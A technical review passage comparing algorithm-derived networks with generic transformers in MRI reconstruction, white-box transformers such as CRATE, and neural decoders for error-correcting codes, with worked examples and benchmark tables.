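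Language models with tied weights did much worse in the comparison by Tay and colleagues. Each cascade in an MRI network applies a similar correction, so the network probably benefits less from separate weights. Using 50 cascades instead of 8 gains 0.46 dB but takes more than six times as long, at about 9 milliseconds per cascade.

### What scaling does to legibility

Scaling these networks enlarges the learned part. The Fourier transform and the mask have no parameters and stay the same size, while SDUM adds up to 759 million learned parameters around them. Most of the computation therefore happens inside Restormer, which is as hard to interpret as the U-Nets in earlier designs.

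SDUM also weakens the separation between steps. In a classical algorithm, each round passes only its current estimate to the next, so the estimates are a complete record of what the rounds exchange. SDUM's cascades also pass on internal features from earlier cascades, so the 18 intermediate images don't contain all the information that later cascades use.

Weight sharing makes the network easier to study, since there is one module of 8 million parameters instead of eight modules with 62 million in total. But the module also receives its position in the chain, so it can behave differently at each position, unlike a round of ISTA. Training a shared network with 15 cascades never covers position 16, so a sixteenth round is not guaranteed to improve the image.

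Training can push each cascade to produce a good image of its own, which would make the chain easier to follow, but accuracy falls when this is the only training signal. Mëhillaj and Konukoglu tested GLEAM, a method that trains every cascade directly against the true image. With 15 cascades of width 32, GLEAM scored 29.33 dB on the less noisy knee slices and 35.76 dB on fourfold accelerated brain scans, compared with 29.90 and 37.42 dB for training on the final image. Training only on a prescribed path of intermediate images, which is one part of the FLAT method, gave 25.50 dB on the knee slices. Qi and colleagues, who developed FLAT, had combined the path with a loss on the final image, and accuracy improved. Making the intermediate images legible may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly if training also includes a loss on the final image.

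### Scaling a generic transformer on the same task

On real scans, a plain vision transformer can be much less accurate than an unrolled network. In *MosaicMRI*, Arguello, Tinaz and colleagues (2026) trained three networks on 61,903 slices of spines, joints and other parts of the musculoskeletal system. At eightfold acceleration, the unrolled network E2E-VarNet scored 38.57 dB, a U-Net 37.44 dB and a vision transformer 36.61 dB, so the transformer had 57% more squared error than E2E-VarNet. All three did better when trained on a mixture of body parts instead of one. Klug and Heckel mention earlier MRI studies in which networks without convolutions needed more data to reach the same accuracy but might also gain more from larger datasets.

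Shang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based simulation unlocks scaling laws for generalizable MRI reconstruction*, simulated scans to make up for the shortage of real ones. Their software takes an ordinary photograph, treats it as anatomy, generates a random arrangement of receiver coils, adds noise and skips lines of k-space. They trained a generic vision transformer with up to 567 million parameters on 1.1 million simulated scans, and its accuracy on real scans from several unfamiliar sources kept rising with model size. When they trained it only on fastMRI brain scans, larger versions overfitted, and beyond a modest size they got worse on unfamiliar scans. This agrees with Klug and Heckel's flat curve for MRI and suggests that the curve is flat partly because the scans in one dataset are similar to each other.

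Shang and colleagues then trained E2E-VarNet and the transformer on the same simulated examples over a comparable range of sizes. E2E-VarNet was competitive on fastMRI brain scans, but the transformer was more accurate overall and clearly better on unfamiliar scans. Sutton's argument would lead us to expect this when data are plentiful. Both networks kept improving with size, so the result is evidence of an offset between their scaling curves but does not establish a difference in slope.

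The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of built-in algorithms. First, it matches the data and roughly the number of parameters, but not the compute, and a transformer that splits an image into thousands of small patches can use far more compute than its parameter count suggests. Second, the only unrolled network it tests is E2E-VarNet, whose estimated coil maps fail on unfamiliar scanners. An unrolled network without those maps, such as UEPS, might have done as well as the transformer.

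The transformer also had help learning the physics. Shang and colleagues wrote the scanner's equations into the simulator that produced its training data, much as Brehmer and colleagues supplied a symmetry through augmented data. The simulation also used the same undersampling as the tests. For a very different mask, Shang and colleagues would probably have to simulate new examples and retrain, but they would not need new patients.

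### Pretrained transformers for heart scans

Pretraining on other images, which helped Lin and Heckel's vision transformer when scans were scarce, also helps with heart scans. In *Beyond Training from Scratch*, Hashmi, Maniparambil and colleagues (2026) tested this on the 2023 and 2024 CMRxRecon datasets. Their baseline, UNETR, combines a transformer encoder with a convolutional decoder and is trained from scratch. They tried replacing the encoder with each of three encoders pretrained on large image collections, froze its weights and trained the rest of the network. All three versions did better than the baseline. With DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled images, accuracy on the 2023 data at fourfold acceleration rose from 31.14 to 32.21 dB.

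At tenfold acceleration, DINOv2 with 5% of the training data matched the baseline with 25%, at 28.4 dB on the 2023 data and 28.0 dB on the 2024 data. Pre-training thus cut the number of heart scans needed for that accuracy to about a fifth. DINOv2's advantage shrank with more training data, falling on the 2024 data from 1.4 dB with 5% of the scans to 0.6 dB with all of them. Fine-tuning a small set of added weights in the encoder usually lowered accuracy when data were scarcest, but with the full 2024 training set it raised DINOv2's accuracy at every acceleration.

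No matched comparison exists between these pretrained transformers and an unrolled network such as SDUM. Hashmi and colleagues compare their networks only with the baseline trained from scratch, on their own split of the data. Their networks receive a single image that combines all the coils, which discards the signal's phase and the differences between coils. SDUM's input keeps both, so even on identical test scans, a difference in performance would partly reflect the input rather than the architecture.

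## Image classification and language: transformers derived from an objective

Designers of MRI networks can build in the physics of the scanner, but no equation links the pixels of a photograph to the label "dog". Designers who want to derive an image classifier have to start from a hypothesis about what makes a good internal representation, express it as an objective, and unroll an optimiser for that objective. CRATE, the best-known transformer designed this way, trails a standard vision transformer (ViT) on ImageNet by 1.6 to 4.8 percentage points at similar parameter counts, and by more at the same width and depth. Later versions have come closer, partly through changes that do not follow from the hypothesis.

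### Sparse rate reduction

Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, based CRATE on the hypothesis that in a good representation the tokens, here image patches, lie close to a few low-dimensional subspaces and have few non-zero entries. They measure compactness with the coding rate, an estimate of how many bits it takes to store the tokens to a precision ε:

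R(Z) = ½ log₂ det( I + d/(Nε²) × ZZᵀ )

Z is a matrix whose N columns are the tokens, each with d entries. The rate R grows as the tokens spread over more directions. If d/(Nε²) × ZZᵀ has a single non-zero eigenvalue of 8, all the tokens lie along one direction and R is ½ log₂ 9, about 1.6 bits. If it has two non-zero eigenvalues, both 4, the tokens have the same total size but spread over two directions, and R is log₂ 5, about 2.3 bits.

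The full objective, which Yu and colleagues call sparse rate reduction, is to maximise

R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z) − λ × (number of non-zero entries in Z)

Rᶜ is the sum of the coding rates of the tokens' projections onto each of K subspaces. A high R keeps the tokens varied, while a low Rᶜ means they are compact within the subspaces. The last term has the same purpose as the sparsity penalty in ISTA. Yu and colleagues fixed only the form of this objective. Each layer has its own subspaces, learned by training on labelled images.

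If the best representations for classification look different, the objective is the kind of incomplete built-in knowledge that Sutton's argument is about.

### One layer of CRATE

Each CRATE layer takes one optimisation step on Rᶜ and then one on the rest of the objective. The first is a step of gradient descent. The exact gradient requires inverting an N × N matrix, so Yu and colleagues approximated it. Up to a constant factor, the result is

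Y = Z + Σₖ Uₖ (UₖᵀZ) softmax( (UₖᵀZ)ᵀ(UₖᵀZ) )

where the columns of Uₖ span subspace k. This is attention with K heads. Each head projects the tokens onto its subspace, compares the projections and moves every token towards the ones that resemble it.

The remaining terms, R and the sparsity penalty, would also need a matrix inverse. Yu and colleagues avoided it by assuming a square dictionary D with nearly orthogonal patterns. Re-expressing the tokens in such a dictionary hardly changes R, which leaves an ordinary sparse coding problem. The layer takes one ISTA step on it, starting from Y:

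next Z = ReLU( Y + step × Dᵀ(Y − DY) − step × λ )

This layer uses ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, instead of soft-thresholding because the codes must not be negative. The next table compares the layer with a standard one of width d.

| Part | Standard layer | CRATE layer |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values | Three matrices per head | One matrix Uₖ per head for all three |
| Combining the heads | Trained output matrix | The same Uₖ in the derivation, a separate trained matrix in practice |
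| Second half of the layer | Two matrices with 4d hidden units between them | One ISTA step with a d × d dictionary |
| Weights per layer | About 12d² | About 3d² |

The separate output matrix departs from the derivation and improves accuracy substantially. In a longer paper of the same year, subtitled *Compression Is All There Is?*, Yu and colleagues report that the Base size scored 70.8% on ImageNet with this matrix and 63.3% with attention exactly as derived. Removing the ISTA step instead lowered accuracy to 61.9%.

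### ImageNet accuracy in 2023

Yu and colleagues trained CRATE and ViT on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 5.7 | 71.5 |
| CRATE-Tiny | 6.1 | 66.7 |
| CRATE-Small | 13.1 | 69.2 |
| ViT-Small | 22.1 | 72.4 |
| CRATE-Base | 22.8 | 70.8 |
| CRATE-Large | 77.6 | 71.3 |

CRATE is 4.8 points behind ViT at about 6 million parameters and 1.6 points behind at about 22 million. But comparing models with similar parameter counts favours CRATE, because its layers have few weights for their width. CRATE-Base is twice as wide as ViT-Small and takes about 40% more compute per image, by a rough count of multiplications.

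The small dataset may also make the gap look smaller than it is. ViT gained only 0.9 points when its size nearly quadrupled, so the number of training images probably limited both networks. Yu and colleagues also pre-trained them on ImageNet-21K, which has 14 million images in 21,841 classes, and fine-tuned them on ImageNet-1K. The table compares networks of the same nominal size, but ViT has considerably more parameters in each row, for example 103 million against 39 million at the Base size.

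| Size | CRATE (%) | ViT (%) | Gap (points) | CRATE's errors relative to ViT's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 62.7 | 71.8 | 9.1 | 1.32 |
| Small | 74.2 | 80.9 | 6.7 | 1.35 |
| Base | 79.5 | 85.8 | 6.3 | 1.44 |

The accuracy gap between CRATE and ViT narrows in percentage points as the models grow, partly because both accuracies are approaching 100%. The ratio of CRATE's error rate to ViT's rises. Three sizes are too few to fit a scaling curve, but they show no sign that CRATE catches up.

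For the Small size, Yu and colleagues also swapped each half of the layer separately. The segmentation score measures how well regions found in the network's internal features overlap with real objects, although the networks were not trained to find objects.

| Attention | Second half of the layer | Accuracy (%) | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE | CRATE | 74.2 | 23.9 |
| CRATE | Standard | 79.2 | 22.0 |
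| Standard | CRATE | 77.8 | 18.4 |
| Standard | Standard | 80.9 | 14.1 |

Replacing CRATE's ISTA step with a standard one recovers 5.0 of the 6.7 points, so CRATE's attention accounts for only 1.7 points of the loss. The modified network also keeps most of its advantage in segmentation.

The segmentation result is the best evidence that CRATE's features are easier to interpret. In one CRATE network, one attention head responded to the legs of different animals and another to their heads. However, a standard ViT can acquire similar properties when trained with DINO, a method that uses unlabelled images. On a harder test, finding and outlining objects in everyday scenes, networks trained on labels had an average detection precision of 1.3 out of 100 for CRATE-Base and 0.4 for ViT-Base. With DINO, CRATE-Base reached 1.6 and ViT-Base 2.5.

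The gap between CRATE and ViT was larger with other training tasks than with classification. Yu and colleagues trained both models to fill in missing image patches, then fine-tuned them on smaller datasets. A CRATE with 45 million parameters scored 0.8 to 5.7 points lower than a ViT with 48 million. Yu and colleagues describe CRATE as the simplest possible construction and did not try to compete with heavily tuned transformers, so some of the gap may reflect a lack of tuning.

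### CRATE as a language model

The longer paper also applies the architecture to text. BERT is a transformer that learns to fill in missing words. Researchers fine-tune such models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. The next table gives average GLUE scores with and without WNLI, a tiny test with two possible answers.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Average of all nine scores | Average without WNLI |
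|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Medium | 41 | 77.5 | 83.4 |
| CRATE-BERT-Base | 61 | 74.4 | 76.7 |
| BERT-Base | 110 | 82.0 | 85.6 |

CRATE's average score is 3.1 points lower than that of BERT-Medium, a model two-thirds its size. The gap widens to 6.7 points without WNLI, a task on which BERT-Medium got only 30% of the questions right, worse than guessing. The BERT models were official releases with their own training history, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture.

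GPT-2 predicts the next word, and its loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct one. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, a 60-million-parameter CRATE had a loss of 3.37, compared with 3.04 for a 64-million-parameter GPT-2 trained with a similar set-up and 2.85 for the standard 124-million-parameter GPT-2. The difference of 0.33 at similar size means that CRATE assigned the correct word a probability about 28% lower on average. This deficit is much clearer than the 1.6-point deficit on ImageNet.

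### Three changes to the sparse-coding step

Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision*, identified the ISTA step as the main obstacle to scaling, which fits the exchange experiment. They changed the step in three ways and called the result CRATE-α. The table shows the effect of these changes on the Base size with patches of 32 × 32 pixels, pre-trained on ImageNet-21K. Each row includes the changes above it.

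| Version | Accuracy (%) | Gain (points) | Does the derivation cover the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CRATE | 68.5 | – | – |
| Dictionary with 4d patterns and two ISTA steps | 73.8 | 5.3 | Yes, as sparse coding |
| Separate dictionary for the output | 75.8 | 2.0 | No |
| Residual connection | 76.5 | 0.7 | No |

The larger dictionary is the best-justified change. The layer now starts from a code of zero, takes two ISTA steps to find a code A for the token, and outputs DA, the reconstruction of the token from its code. This is ordinary sparse coding, and closer to the classical algorithm than the single step in CRATE. But the original objective rewards sparse tokens, and the token this layer outputs is generally not sparse, even though its code is.

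With a separate output dictionary, the layer finds the code using D and then builds its output from a different matrix, E. The sparse coding problem does not contain E, so the output no longer has to resemble the input. The residual connection adds the layer's input back:

output = Y + EA

If E equaled D and the code were accurate, EA would be close to Y and the layer would roughly double every token. The residual connection therefore makes sense only if E has learned to do something other than reconstruction. Yang and colleagues interpret the layer as detecting sparse patterns in a token and using them to refine it. This reasonably describes the layer's form, but the objective no longer determines the refinement.

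The new block also closely resembles the standard one. Starting from a code of zero, the first ISTA step gives ReLU(step × DᵀY − step × λ), which is the hidden layer of an ordinary two-matrix block with a fixed bias. With only this step, Y + EA would be a standard transformer block, but CRATE-α takes a second ISTA step before applying E.

The changes also increased the Base model from 22.8 to 72.3 million parameters. Without a comparison at equal size, it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the better sparse coding rather than the additional weights.

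### How far CRATE-α closed the gap

With patches of 8 × 8 pixels, CRATE-α-Base reached 83.2%, compared with 79.5% for the original CRATE and 85.8% for ViT in the 2023 experiments. The changes closed more than half of the gap at this size. CRATE-α-Large has more than twice as many parameters as the 2023 ViT-Base but scored slightly lower, at 85.1%, although the training recipes differed.

Yang and colleagues also compared their Large model with a ViT of similar compute. On 336 × 336 pixel images, CRATE-α scored 84.6% using 210 billion FLOPs per image, while ViT scored 85.2% using 191 billion. They see the gap narrowing from Base to Large and suggest that CRATE-α can nearly match ViT at large scale. But their Base model used 224 × 224 pixel images, so its larger gap comes partly from the lower resolution.

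Their evidence that CRATE-α scales better than CRATE has a similar weakness. They compare CRATE's gain of 0.5 points from Base to Large with CRATE-α's gains of 1.9 to 3.7 points, but CRATE-Large was trained only on ImageNet-1K, while both sizes of CRATE-α were trained on ImageNet-21K. CRATE also improved strongly with size when trained on the larger dataset.

CRATE-α continued to improve up to its Huge version, which has 527 million parameters. Trained on pairs of images and captions, the Huge version classified ImageNet photographs with 72.3% accuracy without any ImageNet training, 2.5 points more than the Large version. A standard ViT of the same nominal size was more accurate. Others have scaled ViT to 22 billion parameters, so the comparison covers only the lower part of the range of sizes that generic transformers have reached.

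In language modelling, a 57-million-parameter CRATE-α reduced the OpenWebText loss from 3.37 to 3.28, and a 120-million-parameter version reached 3.14. Yang and colleagues had completed only 80% and 55% of the planned training steps, respectively, so longer training would probably have lowered both losses. The larger model still had a higher loss than the 64-million-parameter GPT-2.

### Whether the layers reduce the objective

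Yu and colleagues checked whether trained CRATE layers do what they were derived to do. They ran 1,000 ImageNet images through CRATE-Small, recording Rᶜ after every attention step and the share of non-zero entries after every ISTA step. Both fell from layer to layer in most cases, although the tokens became less sparse in the last layer. This pattern was unclear in untrained networks and strengthened with training. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* also describes the decrease as consistent across layers.

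These measurements omit R, the term that should increase. Each layer also has its own subspaces, so Rᶜ can fall from one layer to the next only because the subspaces changed. Testing the attention step itself requires computing Rᶜ before and after it with the same subspaces.

Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, ran that test on 12 attention steps with random tokens and subspaces. Rᶜ increased at every step, although each step was derived to decrease it.

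They traced the problem to the approximate gradient, and a single number z is enough to show it. Take the rate ½ ln(1 + z²), whose gradient is z/(1 + z²). With z = 0.5 and a step of 0.5, gradient descent gives 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3, so z shrinks as it should. The derivation replaces 1/(1 + z²) with 1 − z², which gives

z − 0.5z + 0.5z³ = 0.31

This is still close, but the attention step omits the term −0.5z. That leaves z + 0.5z³ = 0.56, so the number grows. In the full version, softmax also replaces the products between tokens, but omitting the term has the same effect.

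Hu and colleagues then trained complete networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny photographs, and measured the whole objective with its sign reversed, so that lower is better. In untrained networks, this value fell through about the first nine of 12 layers and then rose. The layers together can therefore improve the objective even though the attention step worsens it. They suspect that the ReLU in the ISTA step compensates.

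Training made the measure worse at almost every layer. This conflicts with what Yu and colleagues reported, but they left out R and used larger networks and images, so the two experiments are hard to compare. Hu and colleagues suggest that the untrained layers compress too much, discarding information that classification needs, and that training undoes some of this.

They also tested how accuracy depends on fidelity to the derivation.

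| Attention step | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| As derived | 76.87 | 43.40 |
| Sign reversed, so that it compresses | 81.52 | 55.11 |
| Output matrix transposed | 85.49 | 60.59 |
| Separate trained output matrix (CRATE) | 86.67 | 62.40 |

Correcting the sign made the network more faithful to the objective and more accurate. But the corrected network was still 5 to 7 points behind the version with a freely trained output matrix, and even an unexplained transposition did better than the correction.

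The objective is still relevant to performance. In a set of trained CRATE variants, those with a better objective value tended to have a smaller gap between training and validation loss, and the objective correlated with this gap more strongly than any other measure Hu and colleagues tried. But adding the objective to the training loss raised CRATE's accuracy by only 0.12 points on each dataset.

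### Energy functions for standard transformers

Other researchers have instead started from the transformer and looked for an energy function that its layers minimise. Hu and colleagues cite *Transformers from an Optimization Perspective* (Yang, Wipf and colleagues, 2022) as an attempt to do this.

A simple case shows how this can work. Let one token z attend to fixed keys kⱼ that also serve as the values, and define

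E(z) = ½‖z‖² − log Σⱼ exp(kⱼ · z)

The gradient of E is z − Σⱼ wⱼkⱼ, where the wⱼ are the softmax weights. A gradient step of length 1 therefore moves z to Σⱼ wⱼkⱼ, which is the output of attention. If the keys are 2 and −2 and z starts at 0.5, two steps move z to 1.52 and then 1.99, and E falls from −1.00 to −1.89 and then −2.00.

An update is a gradient step on some energy only if a small change in entry i affects the update of entry j as much as the same change in entry j affects the update of entry i. The separate key and value matrices of a standard transformer generally violate this condition. Because the layers do not share weights, the stack also need not minimise any single function, even if each layer lowers its own energy. A transformer can therefore be interpreted exactly as minimising an energy only if it has constraints similar to CRATE's shared matrix and also ties weights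 across layers.

Where an energy exists, anyone can compute it after each layer to check whether it falls. This check is useful but reveals little about what the network has learned. ISTA's objective is legible because a person can inspect the patterns in its dictionary. A transformer's energy is defined by millions of trained numbers, and knowing that a layer lowers it does not explain why low energy should correspond to the right answer. The same applies to CRATE's subspaces, so deriving a layer from an objective is weak evidence of legibility on its own.

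### Later designs

The *Token Statistics Transformer* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) starts from another form of the coding-rate objective. Its attention heads measure how strongly the tokens vary along each direction of a subspace and use these statistics to rescale every token. Because it does not compare tokens in pairs, its computation grows linearly with the number of tokens instead of quadratically. The derivation led to a more efficient operation that designers might not have found by modifying standard attention.

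The Probabilistic Transformer starts from a different algorithm, mean-field inference. This algorithm approximates a joint distribution by treating the unknowns as independent and repeatedly updating each one's distribution given the others. Each word has a hidden label, and other hidden variables select which other word it depends on. The updates resemble attention, but they pass probability distributions between rounds instead of arbitrary vectors. All rounds use the same weights and optimize the same objective, unlike the layers of a standard transformer.

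Kuang, Wu and Tu (2026), in *Scaling Probabilistic Transformer via Efficient Cross-Scale Hyperparameter Transfer*, scaled the probabilistic transformer to 400 million parameters. Scaling had been difficult because the network has six settings that a standard transformer lacks, and their best values depend on the learning rate and change as the model grows. They rescaled the probability model so that settings found at 17 million parameters also work at larger sizes. When they varied the settings at random in 62 training runs of a larger model, none lowered the loss by more than 0.4%.

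The Probabilistic Transformer predicted missing words better than BERT at every size, with parameter counts matched, even though Kuang and colleagues tuned BERT separately for each size. They attribute part of this lead to weight tying, which gives their network more computation per parameter. The Universal Transformer, which also ties its weights but has no built-in inference algorithm, did better than both. Each model was trained for a single pass over MiniPile, a small text collection, so the results are weak evidence about training at the scale of current language models.

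Kuang and colleagues did not match the networks on compute. Doing so would probably make the results less favorable to their design, which trains much more slowly because it cannot use FlashAttention, the fast implementation of attention that standard transformers rely on.

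## Error-correcting codes: belief propagation against transformer decoders

A decoder for an error-correcting code has an exact model of the code, because engineers write its rules, whereas the Probabilistic Transformer's model of language may be wrong. But exact decoding takes too long for most codes, so receivers use approximations such as belief propagation. Transformers make far fewer errors than belief propagation on short codes with dense rules, but more on longer codes with sparse rules. A classical algorithm from 1995 also beats them on several short codes. The attention in these transformers follows the rules of the code, so they are not generic.

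### Parity checks and log-likelihood ratios

An (n, k) code turns a message of k bits into a codeword of n bits, and the n − k additional bits let the receiver correct errors. In a linear code, every codeword satisfies a set of parity checks, each of which requires an even number of 1s among certain bits. The parity-check matrix H has one row per check and one column per bit, with a 1 wherever a check includes a bit. The Tanner graph represents H with a node for each bit, a node for each check and an edge for each 1.

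The transmitter sends +1 for a 0 and −1 for a 1, and the channel adds noise. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², a received value y gives the log-likelihood ratio

log( P(bit is 0) / P(bit is 1) ) = 2y/σ²

A positive ratio means the bit is more likely to be 0, a negative one means it is more likely to be 1, and a larger absolute value means more confidence. For example, a ratio of 2.0 means an 88% probability of 0.

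The maximum-likelihood decoder compares the received values with every codeword and picks the best fit. If all messages are equally likely, no decoder has a lower frame error rate, but a code with k = 64 message bits has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ codewords, too many to compare.

In this section, decibels measure signal-to-noise ratio, not image accuracy. A decoder that is 1 dB better needs about 21% less transmitted power to reach the same error rate.

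### Belief propagation on one check

Belief propagation alternates between two kinds of message:

- bit to check = the bit's log-likelihood ratio + the sum of messages from its other checks
- check to bit = 2 artanh( product of tanh(message/2) over the check's other bits )

After the last round, the decoder adds all incoming messages to each bit's own ratio and reads the bit off the sign.

Suppose one check covers three bits with log-likelihood ratios of 2.0, 1.5 and −0.5. Decoded separately, the bits are 0, 0 and 1, which violates the check. The check's message to the third bit is 2 artanh(tanh(1.0) × tanh(0.75)), or about 1.06. Adding it to −0.5 gives 0.56, so the third bit becomes 0. The messages to the other two bits are about −0.31 and −0.38, which leaves them at 1.69 and 1.12. All three bits are now 0, so the check holds.

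The message of 1.06 follows from probability theory. The first two bits are 0 with probabilities of 0.881 and 0.818, so they are equal with probability 0.881 × 0.818 + 0.119 × 0.182 = 0.742. The third bit must be 0 if they are equal and 1 if they are not, so the message is log(0.742/0.258) = 1.06.

With one check, the Tanner graph is a tree and belief propagation gives the exact result. If two checks share two bits, the graph has a cycle of four edges. Evidence from the first bit then travels through one check to the second bit and back through the other check, and belief propagation counts it as independent evidence about the first bit.

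Low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes have few bits in each check, which makes it easier to avoid short cycles. Belief propagation decodes them close to the theoretical limit of the channel, though typically only when the codes are long. BCH codes, a family of algebraic codes, have dense checks and many short cycles, and belief propagation decodes them poorly.

### Learned weights on the messages

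Nachmani, Be'ery and Burshtein (2016), in *Learning to Decode Linear Codes Using Deep Learning*, unrolled belief propagation and put trained weights on the messages:

bit to check = w × the bit's ratio + Σ w′ × messages from its other checks

Each round has its own weights, but the check formula stays the same. Setting every weight to 1 gives ordinary belief propagation, so a well-trained network should do at least as well. The weights can reduce the influence of checks that are in many short cycles.

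Keeping the algorithm also makes training much easier. The network's error rate is the same for every codeword, so it can be trained on noisy copies of the all-zero codeword alone. Nachmani and colleagues estimated that an unrestricted network for the BCH (63,45) code would need examples of all 2⁴⁵ codewords, about 35 trillion. In *On the Design and Performance of Machine Learning Based Error Correcting Decoders* (2024), Yuan, Scheepers and colleagues proved that a network with no hidden layer can perform maximum-likelihood decoding if its weights are the codewords. This network needs no training, but it has 2ᵏ outputs, one for each codeword, so it is practical only for tiny codes.

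With five rounds, the weighted network gained up to 0.75 dB over belief propagation on BCH codes with 63 and 127 bits. When the training loss included the output of every round, the gain on BCH (63,45) reached 0.9 dB, and five rounds of the network matched 50 rounds of belief propagation. A loss on every step also helped the unrolled imaging networks that Eric Chen and colleagues tested.

On a 15-bit BCH code, the network came close to maximum-likelihood decoding, but a significant gap remained on longer codes, probably because each weight is the same for every received word, while the share of a message that repeats old evidence varies. Nachmani and colleagues took their parity-check matrices from a public database and did not try any chosen for having few short cycles. Matrices with fewer short cycles might have achieved some of the gain without training.

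The trained weights for BCH (63,45) ranged from −0.8 to 2.2. A negative weight turns a check's evidence for a 0 into evidence for a 1, which has no justification in probability theory. The network is still easy to inspect edge by edge, but its messages are no longer log-likelihood ratios in the original sense.

### Transformers that follow the Tanner graph

Choukroun and Wolf (2022), in *Error Correction Code Transformer*, kept the graph but replaced the formulas with transformer layers. Their decoder, ECCT, has two kinds of input token:

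- n tokens carry the magnitudes of the received values, which indicate how reliable each bit is.
- n − k tokens carry the syndrome, which records the checks that fail when the receiver rounds every value to a bit.

ECCT predicts which signs the noise has flipped, and the receiver flips them back. Its inputs depend on the noise but not on the codeword, so ECCT can also be trained on the all-zero codeword alone.

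Yuan and colleagues give an example with seven bits and three checks. Noise flips the sign of the fourth value, which arrives with a magnitude of 0.18, the smallest of the seven, and all three checks fail. Only the fourth bit takes part in all three checks, so the magnitudes and the failed checks both point to it. A correct output is negative for that bit alone.

A mask derived from H restricts the attention. Two bits can exchange information only if they share a check, and a bit and a syndrome token can do so only if the check for that token includes the bit. *FM-Receiver* (2026), which describes a neural receiver for wireless signals, presents the mask as a way to build knowledge of the code into attention. *Hybrid Mamba-Transformer Decoder for Error-Correcting Codes* (2025) replaces half of the attention layers with Mamba layers, which process the tokens as a sequence, and also restricts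 the Mamba layers with a mask derived from H.

CrossMPT, a 2024 successor to ECCT, is closer to belief propagation. It keeps bits and checks in separate groups. In each layer, the bits first attend to the checks that include them, and then the checks attend to the bits they include, so two bits can influence each other only through a check.

| Decoder | Fixed in advance | Left to training |
|---|---|---|
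| Belief propagation | Graph and formulas | Nothing |
| Neural belief propagation | Graph and formulas | Weights on the messages |
| CrossMPT | Exchange between bits and their own checks | Messages and updates |
| ECCT | Exchange within each check | Messages and updates |
| ECCT without its mask | Syndrome in the input | Everything else |

The mask restricts attention more for some codes than for others. Yan, Zhu and colleagues report in *Error Correction Code Transformer: From Non-unified to Unified* (2024) that ECCT's mask allows attention between 25% of token pairs for an LDPC (121,60) code, 49% for BCH (63,36) and 84% for BCH (127,120). On the last code, ECCT is almost a generic transformer that receives the syndrome as input.

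### Removing or tightening the mask

Yan and colleagues trained their own decoder with and without a mask derived from the parity-check matrix H. The mask reduced the training loss by a third and improved performance by 0.7 dB at a bit error rate of 10⁻⁵ and 0.9 dB at a frame error rate of 10⁻⁴. Their standard training run covers 512 million noisy codewords, so a shortage of examples probably doesn't explain the mask's benefit.

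This is not quite a test of ECCT, because Yan and colleagues' decoder uses one learned table of attention weights for all heads. They had found that the heads of a trained ECCT attend to much the same tokens. The table does not depend on the received word, so it is more like the fixed weights of neural belief propagation than ordinary attention. A fully generic transformer could adapt its attention to each received word and might lose less without a mask.

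A tighter mask can also help. Many parity-check matrices describe the same code, because adding two checks gives another valid check. *How to Mask in Error Correction Code Transformer* (Seong-Joon Park, Kwak and colleagues, 2023) rewrites each matrix in systematic form, in which n − k of the bits appear in only one check each. Polar codes are another family with dense checks. The usual matrix for the polar (64,22) code has a check that includes every bit, so the usual mask lets all bits attend to each other. Using systematic form increased the share of blocked pairs from 52% to 82%.

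The next table shows the ratio of ECCT's bit errors with the usual matrix to its bit errors with the systematic one, at 6 dB. The large network has three times as many layers as the small one and is four times as wide, so its layers contain roughly 48 times as many weights in total.

| Code | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| BCH (31,11) | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| BCH (31,16) | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| BCH (63,30) | 1.5 | 2.1 |
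| BCH (63,45) | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Polar (64,22) | 1.5 | 8.9 |
| Polar (64,32) | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Polar (64,48) | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The sparser mask helped on six of the seven codes, and on four of those six it helped the large network more. Over this range of sizes, there is little sign that larger transformers benefit less from the constraint. But the systematic matrix also changes the syndrome, so the mask may not account for all of the improvement. The networks were probably not equally well tuned either, since doubling the width of a six-layer ECCT from 64 to 128 increased its bit error rate on BCH (63,30) more than sevenfold.

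### Accuracy on short codes

Yan and colleagues also collected results for several decoders, shown in the table as wrong bits per 10,000 at 5 dB. Autoregressive belief propagation, from 2021, is a more elaborate learned version of the algorithm. The last column shows Yan and colleagues' own decoder, which handles many codes.

| Code | Belief propagation | Autoregressive belief propagation | ECCT | Multi-code decoder |
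|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar (64,32) | 46 | 5.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Polar (128,64) | 60 | 11 | 6.4 | 0.98 |
| BCH (31,16) | 28 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| BCH (63,45) | 39 | 10 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| LDPC (49,24) | 2.8 | 0.84 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| LDPC (121,60) | 7.4 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| MacKay (96,48), sparse | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| CCSDS (128,64), sparse | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

On the four dense codes at the top, ECCT makes 5 to 25 times fewer bit errors than belief propagation. On three of the four sparse codes it makes about half as many, and on LDPC (49,24) about four fifths as many. The learned version of belief propagation does better than ECCT on all four sparse codes, but ECCT is slightly ahead on two other LDPC codes of length 121. Keeping the algorithm therefore reduces accuracy mainly where its approximation is poor. Where the graph suits the algorithm, training its messages seems to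 work about as well as replacing them with a transformer.

### Longer codes

Lau, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interplay Between Belief Propagation and Transformer*, tested whether transformers keep their lead on longer LDPC codes. Their decoder uses CrossMPT's alternating layout and adds more of belief propagation to it:

- Its syndrome inputs are real numbers instead of bits, and belief propagation's check formula produces them.
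- At the end, it combines bits and checks only along the edges of the Tanner graph.
- Its training loss also penalises outputs that probably violate a check.

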